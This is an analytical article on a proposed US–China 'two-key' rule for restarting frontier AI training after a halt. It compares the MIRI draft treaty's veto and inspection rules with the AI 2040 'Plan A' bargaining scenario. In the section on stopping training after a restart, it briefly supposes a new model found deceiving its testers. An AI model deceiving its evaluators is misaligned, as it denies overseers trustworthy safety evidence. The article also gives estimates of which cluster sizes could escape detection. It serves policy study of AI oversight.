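# Requiring both US and Chinese consent to resume frontier AI training

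## What a two-key rule for restarting AI training would be

A two-key rule for AI training is a proposed arrangement between the United States and China that would apply after the two countries had agreed to halt training of the most powerful AI systems. Training could then resume only if both governments approved, and no group of other states could overrule a refusal by either one.

Frontier AI training is not currently halted, and neither government appears to have proposed a two-key rule for restarting it after a halt. US–Chinese talks in 2026 led to a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, but not to any limit on training. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry in September 2026 about American calls to slow AI down, its spokesperson backed the United Nations as the main channel for governing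 the technology, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

Researchers have done the detailed thinking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest design, a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

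### Training runs and how to count them

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. A training run determines their values. Computers feed the model text or other data, measure the error in its output, adjust the weights to reduce it, and repeat this over trillions of fragments of text. Using the finished model to answer questions or do work is a separate activity called inference.

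The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. For language models, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That would be slightly too large for the MIRI draft, which has two thresholds. States would prohibit any run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone could do smaller runs freely. The upper threshold is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at 5 × 10²⁴, so developers could not repeat those runs. The draft sets the threshold low because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and a limit set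 too high could be disastrous.

A count of operations is only a rough measure of ability, because training methods improve. The MIRI paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Even at the threefold rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, close to the threshold below which nobody needs permission. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that AI would keep improving under a cap on computation, through better data and algorithms.

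### Why chips make large runs visible

Inspectors can find a building full of chips, but not an algorithm. Computing capacity is usually counted in H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a developer gets half that speed in practice, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. Ten thousand would pass 10²⁴ in under three days. The MIRI draft would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

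Clusters of ten thousand chips are hard to hide because they draw a lot of power and need a lot of cooling. The research group Epoch AI tracks such sites from the outside. Its *Huawei Horinger* estimates one data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and other evidence. The supply of chips is also concentrated. One Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

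Smuggled chips are a gap in this picture. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be enough for 66 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. New chips are fairly easy to track from the factory, as Barnett argues, but chips that sellers have already dispersed, especially without records, are much harder to find.

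### What a halt would stop and what it would leave running

Under a MIRI-style halt, developers would stop large training runs, and researchers would stop work that would make general-purpose models more capable or defeat the monitoring. People could keep using existing models. Small training runs and narrow applications such as self-driving cars would continue.

The rule treats training and running models differently because they need different amounts of hardware. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett points out that a cluster of only a few can run it. Governments can plausibly watch the places where training happens, but watching every place where somebody could run a model is a far larger job. They can skip it unless a catastrophically dangerous model already exists when the halt begins, in which case inspectors would also have to monitor that model's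 use, down to quite small clusters.

### Where the keys come from

The term "dual key" comes from the Cold War. In March 1957 President Eisenhower and Prime Minister Macmillan discussed stationing American nuclear missiles in Britain, and under a 1958 agreement the Royal Air Force operated 60 Thor missiles at 20 air stations until 1963. The warheads stayed in American custody. To launch a missile, a British officer had to turn one key, which started the launch sequence, and an American officer had to turn another, which armed the warhead, so each government could veto the weapon's use.

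The two-person rule is a similar practice within a single government. In an American Minuteman crew, two officers check a launch order against sealed codes and then turn their keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. This protects against a rogue or mistaken individual, whereas the Thor keys addressed the possibility that two governments might want different things.

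A two-key rule for AI takes its name from the Thor missile arrangement but lacks most of the machinery that enforced it. If the American officer withheld the key, the warhead stayed unarmed, whatever the British government wanted. If China refuses to let AI training resume, American companies still have their chips, engineers and electricity. The restraints on them are their own government's promise, inspection and the fear of how China would respond. Finke describes a more favourable case from the literature, in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can stop AI development by withholding its key. But Finke's own analysis assumes that no such hardware is in place and that states comply mainly to protect their reputations.

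A missile crew only has to establish that an order is genuine, but governments deciding on a restart would have to judge whether training had become safe enough, using evidence that experts may well dispute. Britain and the United States were also allies facing a common enemy, while the two holders of the AI keys would be each other's main rival. Either might refuse for reasons that have little to do with safety.

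### What the governments would be consenting to

"Approval to resume training" can mean at least three things, and they give the key-holders very different amounts of power.

The two governments' consent can apply to the general limit. If both agreed to raise it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, every developer could train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 without asking again, and neither government would have any further say over who trained what below the new limit. Such decisions would be rare, and each would have a large effect. Finke calls a condition for raising the limit a relaxation condition, and notes that a high enough limit amounts to ending the agreement.

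The governments could instead keep the ceiling where it is and approve training runs one at a time, with each approval specifying the developer, site, maximum size and methods. The draft treaty already has coalition authorities do this for runs between its two thresholds. Applying it to frontier training would let each key-holder examine the other's projects closely and object to any of them. It would also require developers to reveal a good deal about their methods to a rival government, which they would surely resist.

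In the most intrusive version, the chips themselves would work only while they held a valid licence from both governments. This comes closest to the Thor keys, since a refusal would physically stop the hardware. But unless the chips could distinguish training from inference, a refusal would also shut down permitted uses. A dispute over training could then cut off hospitals and businesses that were only running existing models. The MIRI paper calls for tamper-resistant controls on chips partly because finer control would allow more safe use with fewer inspections.

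### Starting, continuing and stopping

A rule for restarting also has to cover what happens after training resumes. Two rules that both require two approvals can differ on this.

| | Two approvals to start, one objection to stop | Two approvals for any change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting training during the halt | Both must approve | Both must approve |
| Continuing after a restart | Allowed while neither objects | Allowed without further approval |
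| Stopping again | Either government alone can require it | Both must agree |
| The two disagree during the halt | The halt continues | The halt continues |
| The two disagree after a restart | Training stops | Training continues |

The two rules are identical until training restarts. Suppose both governments approve a restart, and a year later Chinese scientists find signs that a new model is deceiving its testers, but American officials think the result is a fluke. China can halt training in both countries if one objection is enough, but if every change needs two approvals, training continues until American officials agree to stop.

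Who can stop training also affects the first decision to approve it. A government risks less by approving now if it knows it can call a stop later. If a stop needs the rival's agreement, a cautious government has good reason to delay its first approval. But a government that can stop training alone can also threaten to do so, during a dispute about tariffs, for example, and developers may hesitate to spend billions on a run that either government can interrupt.

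An order to stop can end a training run in progress, but it cannot reliably remove a model that a run has already produced. The weights of the largest open models take up around a terabyte, which anyone can copy, and Barnett argues that a state might be unable to prove to others that it had deleted every copy. One country's objection therefore offers much better protection before a dangerous model exists than after.

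Both rules also require a choice of deadlock default, which is whether the halt continues or lapses when the key-holders disagree. In the table the halt continues, because it has no end date and only two approvals can lift it, so the government that wants to wait gets its way. If the halt instead ran for five years and needed both approvals to be renewed, a disagreement would let it lapse, and the government that wants to train would only have to withhold its approval until the date passed. Each country has a veto in both cases, over the restart in the first and over the continuation of the halt in the second. A rule that requires both countries to consent therefore has to specify which of these they are consenting to.

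### Why the United States and China

The United States and China hold most of the AI computing power that a halt would have to control, but the United States holds far more. According to Epoch AI's figures from October 2026, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, and the remaining 18% or so elsewhere. China's share looks smaller when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips.

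China is much closer to the US in the quality of its models than in its stock of chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that the American frontier had reached 93 days earlier. Some other estimates are longer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre put the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek eight months behind, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, suggested a much smaller gap. On hacking skills, the best open-weight model, also Chinese, trails by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models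 are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Stanford HAI describes the gap between the two countries' top models as almost closed.

These studies test different skills at different dates, so their results may differ. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is three to seven months. This estimate covers only released models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

A gap this short is the main reason for wanting both countries in a halt. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months; on Raschka's measure it would now take about three. It could take longer, because some of China's progress depends on America's. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists smuggled chips and distillation (training a model on the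 outputs of a stronger one) among the American sources of Chinese capability, and argues that what matters is how the gap would change if the United States slowed down. A halt by both countries would last longer, but not indefinitely. The MIRI authors expect that without enforcement against everyone else, the next-closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

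## The case for requiring both approvals, as a draft treaty sets it out

The MIRI draft has no end date, so its halt would last until somebody changed the rules. Its fifteen articles give that power to the United States and China jointly. Some decisions need a signature from each government, while for others it may be enough that neither objects.

Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration, call its numbers best guesses and expect governments to negotiate their own version. The November 2025 text is MIRI's revision of *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and relied on a more centralised international authority. The revision leaves most of the checking to the American and Chinese governments. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes the same consent rules as the November text and adds that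 the two countries may "perhaps ultimately" remain the only members of the governing council.

### The Council and its technical agency

Article III would set up two bodies. The Executive Council, with the United States and China as its initial members, would decide policy, adopt the budget and approve inspections of suspected sites. The Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips, monitoring training runs and updating the limits. The Council would appoint the Technical Body's head, the Director-General, for a four-year term, renewable once.

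The Council must reach consensus on all "proactive" decisions, and a proposal fails if the members cannot agree. The draft does not define "proactive", but the word presumably covers anything that changes the status quo. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

| Decision | What the draft requires | If one government refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Written approval from a US and a Chinese inspector | The run does not start |
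| Pause a run in progress | An order from the technical body | A veto may cancel the order |
| Change the 10²⁴ limit | A change by the technical body that neither government vetoes, or possibly approval by both | The old limit stays |
| Keep an emergency change beyond 30 days | Approval by both | The change lapses |
| Amend the treaty | Approval by both | The treaty stays as it is |
| Inspect a suspected site | Approval by both | No inspection takes place |
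| Find that a country broke the rules | Approval by both | The Council makes no finding |

A deadlock therefore keeps the training limits in place, as MIRI wants, but it also blocks some things the halt needs. If the two governments could not agree on a Director-General, the post would stay empty, and nobody could propose new limits or impose emergency ones. Either government could also block the budget, and Article III has no fallback, such as carrying over last year's. The agency that checks the limits could then run out of money, even though the limits would still be law.

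### A request to train at 5 × 10²³ FLOP

Suppose an American company wants to train a new model to translate legal documents. The model has about 40 billion parameters and the training data contains 2 trillion tokens, so the run takes roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP. A thousand H100s working at half their top speed would finish it in about twelve days. The run is half the size of the largest that the draft permits and fifty times the size at which approval becomes necessary. Under Article IV, the request would go through these steps:

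1. The US government reports the run to the technical body before it starts. The report includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP.
2. The technical body's staff examine the data under supervision. They can turn the request down if the company does not let them see enough. They also settle which small changes the company may make while training is under way.
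3. Inspectors representing the United States and China, physically present at the data centre, check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist that the technical body maintains.
4. Each side's inspectors approve the run in writing, refuse it or require changes. Training can begin only when both sides have signed.
5. The technical body monitors the run and can ask for copies of the partly trained model. It can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour. Under Article XIII, it can also test the finished model.

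Step 4 is a two-key rule in the strict sense, because either government can block the run by doing nothing. Article IV sets no deadline for an answer and does not limit the grounds for refusal. If the company thought a Chinese refusal unfair, the US government could raise a dispute under Article XI, but the dispute would end up in the Council, where China has a veto. A Chinese company would depend on American inspectors in the same way.

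The example has to involve a new model because the draft sets a lower ceiling, 10²³ FLOP, for post-training, in which developers refine a model they have already trained. Any further training of a model from before the agreement counts as post-training, so nobody could ordinarily spend 5 × 10²³ FLOP improving one. The definition also seems to cover refining new models. If the company spent 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP on initial training and 1.5 × 10²³ on refinement, it would exceed the lower ceiling, although Scher and colleagues explain in their commentary that they meant this ceiling for older models.

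The draft is also inconsistent about secrecy. Article IV would let the technical body's staff see the company's data under protections against copying, and would bar inspectors from carrying storage devices out of the building. Article X would require the technical body to pass everything it receives to both governments unfiltered. Read literally, Article X would give the Chinese government the American company's training code.

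A cautious government has less power once training has begun, because the draft requires both governments' approval to start a run but gives neither a clear right to stop one. Suppose both sides sign off on an American company's run, and a week later the technical body sees something alarming and orders a pause. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and Article III makes no exception for safety orders, so the United States could apparently cancel the pause and let the company finish. Article IV does not clearly allow China's inspectors to withdraw their approval, either. Since inspectors can require modifications before they sign, they might be able to demand a right to stop the run.

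### A proposal to raise the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose that, several years into the halt, the Director-General concludes that developers could safely train at 10²⁵ FLOP. This would raise the limit tenfold, but companies had already passed that level before the halt. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had exceeded it by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. The technical body would also have its own test results from models trained during the halt, but these would normally cover only models up to 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would have to extrapolate to larger ones.

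The articles differ on the next step. In Article III, the technical body "proposes" changes to technical definitions. The proposal would then have to be adopted, presumably by the Council, which acts by consensus, so both governments would have to approve. In Article IV, the technical body "may modify" the training limits, and in Article XIV it "may change" definitions subject to a veto. Under that wording, the limit would rise unless one of the governments objected.

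The two readings give different results only if one government does not answer. Suppose the United States approves, while China's ministries disagree among themselves and send no reply. If the change needs both approvals, the limit stays at 10²⁴, but if it only has to avoid a veto, the limit rises to 10²⁵ without any decision by China.

Most of the wording favours the reading that the technical body's changes to the limits stand unless a Council member vetoes them. Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the technical body can decide quickly, but that any Council member can veto its decisions. The 2026 summary also says that the technical body updates the limits and that Council members can veto its decisions. But an emergency change to a limit lasts only thirty days unless the Council approves it, and that rule would make little sense if the technical body could make the same change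 permanently without approval. A government that cared about the limit would want the text to settle the point.

A formal amendment might be necessary instead. The 10²⁴ figure is in Article II, and Article XIV requires consensus for amendments, which it defines as revisions to the agreement's main body and articles. But Article XIV also lets the technical body change specific definitions, and reserves amendments for "fundamental" revisions to the articles' purposes or the governance structure. It is unclear whether a tenfold rise would qualify as fundamental. A rise to 10³⁰ ought to, because it would end the halt in practice. Scher and colleagues expect that a real treaty might leave such numbers out of its main text, which would partly resolve the difficulty.

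The inspectors reduce the danger of this ambiguity. Every run above 10²² FLOP needs both governments' written approval, even if the upper limit is raised. If the limit rose to 10²⁵ FLOP because China had failed to reply, China could still refuse to sign for any run of that size. Removing the signature requirement would take an amendment, which China would have to agree to.

Exceptions are a weaker point. Article IV lets the technical body authorise safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General", subject to a veto. An exception can allow a run above the upper limit under the technical body's oversight, or create a presumption that the body will approve smaller runs. It is unclear whether either kind of exception would still require the inspectors' signatures. If not, a frontier-sized run could go ahead as long as neither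 government objected.

The draft is also unclear about whether reversing an increase in the limit requires both governments' consent or whether either can do it alone. If China became alarmed a year after an increase and the technical body ordered a return to 10²⁴, the United States could veto the order. But no article sets a deadline for vetoes, so China might still be able to veto the original increase and restore the old limit by itself.

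### Emergency changes

The Director-General can change some rules immediately when inaction would pose a security risk. Suppose testers find that a new model trained with 8 × 10²³ FLOP gives amateurs effective help with making a biological weapon. The Director-General lowers the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP the same day. The change lasts thirty days, and both governments must approve it for it to stay in force after that. If the United States withholds approval because it thinks the test was flawed, the limit returns to 10²⁴.

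In this case a deadlock favours the less worried government. The harm is limited for training runs, because China could refuse to sign for any new run between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. But the Director-General can also make emergency changes to the boundaries of restricted research and to the size of unmonitored chip cluster that people may keep, and the inspectors' signatures offer no protection there. If somebody invented a way to train dangerous models on very few chips, the Director-General could cut the permitted cluster from 16 H100-equivalents to eight, but a month later either government could restore the old limit by withholding its approval. It is unclear whether the Director-General could then reissue the order.

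A different rule could require both governments to approve a looser limit in writing, but let a tighter one stand until both agreed to drop it. This would suit MIRI's aims, but it would give an overcautious Director-General, backed by one government, a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues raise a similar concern in their notes on revising the agreement, where they warn that overzealous actors could impose misguided restrictions that inconvenience the public for little or no benefit.

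### Why MIRI wants both governments to agree

Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join the coalition but very few governments to control its rules, partly because AI changes quickly and the limits may have to change with it. The treaties they cite as precedents support this argument. Formal amendments to the Biological Weapons Convention are rare, and its members rely on non-binding measures from five-yearly conferences. States have never formally amended the Outer Space Treaty. A council of two should be faster than a worldwide vote, though two rivals may well take longer to agree than a dozen allies.

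Scher and colleagues also want formal power to match actual power. No halt would work without both the United States and China, and either would have a strong reason to leave or cheat if other states could outvote it on a matter it considered vital. A veto gives each government some assurance that joining will not give its rival control of its AI policy. The draft does not rule out a larger Council, but under Article III each new member would also have a veto.

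Their third reason is stability. Scher and colleagues describe the agreement as resilient to short-term pressure, and they want major revisions to be difficult. If American AI companies persuaded a president facing a recession to lift the limits, the United States would still need China's consent. The protection is weaker when both governments face the same pressure. Two leaders who both wanted faster growth could relax the limits together, and neither the technical body nor any other state could stop them.

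MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) also tries to explain why two rivals would accept such an arrangement, comparing it to wartime alliances between enemies, such as Britain and the Soviet Union against Germany, or China's Nationalists and Communists against Japan. MIRI considers it plausible that one government would be fairly confident that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) would kill everyone, while the other would have enough doubt to hesitate. A two-key rule would then let the more frightened government decide how long the halt lasted.

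The wartime comparison also suggests a problem because, as MIRI notes, coalitions last only as long as the threat does. In 1945 the Allies could see that Germany and Japan had surrendered, and the Chinese parties soon went back to fighting each other. No comparable event would show two governments that AI had become safe. The government that had only had doubts about AI's safety would probably be satisfied first, and the two-key rule would then require it to continue a halt it no longer thought necessary.

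### When the halt would end

Scher and colleagues intend the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. They think a pause of five years might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short. They leave the details open, but suggest that the conditions for lifting the restrictions might include:

- a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), with a record over several years of solving problems
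- an established consensus that its methods work for superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution

World leaders might add requirements on unemployment, the concentration of power and geopolitical stability.

These conditions appear in the paper's discussion of the agreement, not in any of its fifteen articles. Consent is the only legal test for lifting the halt. The Council would have no duty to lift it once the conditions were met, so China could still refuse, and the two governments could agree to restart training before any were met.

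This looseness is reasonable because officials deciding in 2040 should know far more about what counts as evidence of safety than anyone drafting a treaty in 2025. A fixed test could turn out to be meaningless, or a dangerous model could pass it easily. But without any agreed test, a government can refuse consent without showing that the evidence falls short.

Some of the suggested conditions would also be hard to apply. "Consensus" is a useful condition only if the governments settle in advance whose agreement counts. If American and Chinese experts split along national lines, each government could cite a consensus of its own. The two governments would also have to create the monitored development project before it could provide evidence, which means agreeing on where to put it, who should run it and what it could train when they had not yet agreed that training was safe.

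Another difficulty is that researchers would have to build the research record mostly on models within the limits and on older, larger ones, and methods that work on those models might fail on more powerful systems. The two governments might therefore need to permit some training above the limit before they had enough evidence to end the halt. The exception for safety evaluations could allow such experiments. Scher and colleagues would rather wait a long time than risk resuming early, because they doubt that anyone could soon justify trusting AI systems to do alignment research for us.

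### Inspections that the suspected country can block

The consensus rule works worst when one of the two governments is the suspect. Suppose American satellites find a large, undeclared building in western China with the power supply and cooling of an AI data centre. Under Article X, the United States can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The Council has to approve it by consensus, and the article does not require a suspected member to stand aside, so China can block the inspection by voting no. The United States could do the same if China suspected an American site.

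If the Council approved, China would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another party could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. China could delete files in that time, but it could hardly remove ten thousand chips unseen. The members of the inspection team would still need China's approval, and China would not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

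Scher and colleagues modelled this mechanism on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default. Any member can request a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, so a suspected country cannot stop it alone. The draft would give the United States and China an immunity that other members would not have, since a suspected state outside the Council has no vote.

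The same problem affects disputes. Under Article XI, a country that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If this does not settle the matter, the complaining country can take it to the Council, which can require more monitoring, order the offender to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. MIRI describes the Council as a possible neutral arbitrator. It could play that role in a dispute between two other states, but if the United States accused China, they would be the Council's only members and either could prevent a finding.

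The draft compensates for this by letting each power check on the other independently. Both governments would run their own verification programmes, using satellites, intercepted communications and other intelligence. They would promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring or hide things from it. The technical body would share all its information with both governments. Parties would also have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. None of this requires the Council's approval. Inspectors could be present continuously at declared data centres, so challenge inspections matter mainly for sites a country has kept secret.

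How well this would work depends on the size of the secret site. The table sets the chance of detection, as Scher and colleagues judge it, against the time that each cluster would need at half its top speed:

| H100-equivalents | Chance of detection, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | May be quite difficult to find | About 8 months | About 320 years |
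| 1,000 | Unclear | 23 days | About 32 years |
| 10,000 | Probably possible to find | 2.3 days | About 3 years |
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | Under 6 hours | Under 4 months |

The last column uses the approximate size of the largest training runs in 2025. A country could probably break the 10²⁴ limit on a cluster that its rival never found. To repeat a 2025 frontier run within a year, it would need more than 30,000 H100-equivalents, and its rival would probably notice a cluster that large. Independent intelligence is therefore much better protection against a secret frontier project than against smaller violations, though that protection would weaken as training methods improved.

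Finding a building also doesn't prove what it contains. An undeclared AI cluster of that size would itself violate the agreement, but China could say the building housed ordinary computers, and satellite images might not settle the matter. Blocking the inspection would look suspicious, though a government might also do so to protect a military secret.

The United States would then have to decide alone. Article XII allows a country with credible evidence of prohibited AI development to take "protective actions", which range up to cyberattacks and military strikes. These must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, but they do not need the Council's prior permission. A government could therefore attack a suspected data centre without its rival's consent, though it would need that consent to inspect it. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but the country that took it can presumably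 block an adverse finding.

Scher and colleagues could remove this anomaly by adopting the Chemical Weapons Convention's default, so that a challenge inspection would go ahead unless both Council members voted against it. A government could then no longer block inspections of its own territory by itself, but resuming training would still require both governments' consent.

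## The case for ending a halt by bargaining, a deadline or an expert finding

Under the MIRI draft, a government that is never satisfied can prolong the halt indefinitely. Other researchers doubt that such a halt would last, or that governments would agree to one. Their alternatives are to have the two governments bargain over each step, to set a date on which the limits expire, or to let scientists and the public judge safety.

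### Plan A: keep training, but slowly

The most detailed plan for bargaining is *AI 2040* (July 2026), a year-by-year story by the nonprofit AI Futures Project about how the world might reach superintelligence safely. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040* calls the course it describes Plan A, and the group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

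In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before AI would otherwise have become superintelligent. They pause new training while they locate each other's chips and set up monitoring, then let companies train again under a ceiling on how capable a model may be. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains that both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and rate. In 2035 they stop raising it, when models are about as capable as the best human experts. Those models work on alignment until 2040, when development resumes and continues to superintelligence.

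Plan A therefore has two restarts. The early one depends on whether the monitoring works, which inspectors can check. The one in 2040 depends on whether more powerful AI would be safe, which is much harder to establish.

Plan A would let training continue because its authors expect any deal to break down eventually and want to solve alignment first. They treat a complete halt, which they call Plan S, as a serious alternative. One of them wrote in the comments on the launch post that it might even be better than Plan A.

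Plan A would also require companies to publish their AI research, though not the weights of their best models. Dozens of companies could then catch up with the leaders, so a government would have less reason to fear that its rival was about to pull ahead in secret. Regulators and outside researchers could also spot a dangerous method early.

But publication helps secret projects too. One commenter wanted strict limits on sharing discoveries, because a much more efficient training method could make controls on large data centres useless. But another pointed out that if secrecy left only the American and Chinese governments with such a method, each could use it without the other knowing. One of the scenario's authors added that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

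### How two presidents settle a dispute

The scenario includes the kind of disagreement a two-key rule would have to handle. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model learn new skills on the job from small amounts of data. This would be very valuable but would undermine safety testing, because testers examine a model before its release and this one would keep changing afterwards.

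Because the research is public, people around the world notice quickly. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators and independent assessors want a ban. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other. Xi Jinping eventually agrees to ban the method if the United States does the same, and regulators work out the details. More generally, countries in the scenario ban a practice everywhere when a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

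Under the MIRI draft, an American inspector could have stopped the Chinese company's training run by refusing to sign. In Plan A, the United States has to persuade or pressure China. The United States succeeds, but in this example the more worried country is also the stronger one. If an American company had made the discovery and Chinese regulators had objected, China would have had less to bargain with, and the company might have gone ahead with the method.

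An advantage of bargaining is that a government that is only slightly worried can give way in return for something it wants more, such as access to chips. The two sides can also deal with problems that nobody foresaw when they signed. Governments with vetoes can bargain too, but the veto gives whichever side prefers the halt a much stronger starting position.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

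The two sides bargain under the threat of sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI, and named this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Plan A would deliberately make the sabotage easy. In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada, where American forces could quickly reach them, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia.

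American chips would also need a steady supply of encrypted "continue" messages from China, as Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it could disable the American chips by withholding the messages. The United States could do the same to China's chips, so each country could destroy the other's computing power if it was willing to lose its own.

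As with the Thor missile keys, each government could physically stop the other's hardware, but it would risk much more by doing so than by refusing consent. A government loses very little by refusing to sign for a training run. It would disable its rival's chips only if it feared the run more than losing its own chips, and a moderately worrying safety report would hardly make it that afraid.

The threat also becomes less believable as AI becomes more valuable. In the scenario, each American receives a share of the wealth that AI creates. According to Alexander, this share rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. These figures are extremely optimistic, but even with much slower growth, a president would become increasingly reluctant to switch off the chips that produced this income.

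If the threat failed altogether, Plan A could leave the world worse off than no deal would have. The two countries would have built many data centres before anyone had solved alignment, and companies could use them all to race. Forethought calls these stockpiled chips "dry tinder". They matter little to somebody who thinks the ordinary race is 99% likely to kill everyone, because the risk can hardly rise. But somebody who puts the risk at 10%, and expects a shortage of chips to slow AI's progress, should worry that the stockpile would end that shortage.

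Politics could be an obstacle too. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an objection that Canadian voters would never let China build thousands of data centres in Canada after choosing it as a soft target for the United States. Mowshowitz thinks they might if it made economic sense.

### Does Plan A need a decision procedure?

The July 2026 critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A contains only half a deal. The plan explains in detail how each country would monitor the other and could cripple the other's economy, but it says very little about how they would settle disagreements before resorting to economic damage. International agreements are usually supposed to limit the role of force. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, exists partly so that the stronger country does not automatically win.

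The critic expects this gap to put governments off signing. Each would accept a definite danger, that its main rival could wreck its economy, in exchange for protection against an uncertain one. If China came to depend on AI chips less than the United States did, it might even gain from triggering the destruction. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can clearly detect a missile launch, whereas the warning signs of dangerous AI would come from experts who often disagree.

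One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The author argued that even without a better procedure, public research and the threat of compute destruction would be a large improvement on the present race. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) acknowledged that much about the plan's feasibility was uncertain and called for equally detailed scenarios of competing plans.

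The reply gives a reason to prefer Plan A to a race, but it does not explain what happens if Beijing or Washington refuses to compromise. The critic suspects that no procedure would suit both countries, since neither would want a third country to have the deciding vote. A two-key rule needs no deciding vote, because the limits stay in place if the two countries disagree. But the rule would remove the feature Plan A values most, which is that development continues while the deal lasts.

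### What would allow the 2040 restart

Alexander makes the 2040 restart depend on confidence in alignment and does not mention a vote. Once people were very certain that AI systems were aligned, they would give those systems final control over the most dangerous government powers, such as nuclear weapons. Elected presidents and party leaders would keep control of everyday policy. The AI systems would then help decide when to build superintelligence. In the story, that work begins soon after the handover, but Alexander attributes this to "narrative flow" and would let the AI systems wait until 2100 if they thought it necessary.

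Neither government could easily restart training alone, because the two raise the ceiling together and each can disable the other's chips. Both would probably have to be willing, much as under a two-key rule, but neither would have a legal right to refuse. So a reluctant China could hold out only as long as it could resist American pressure.

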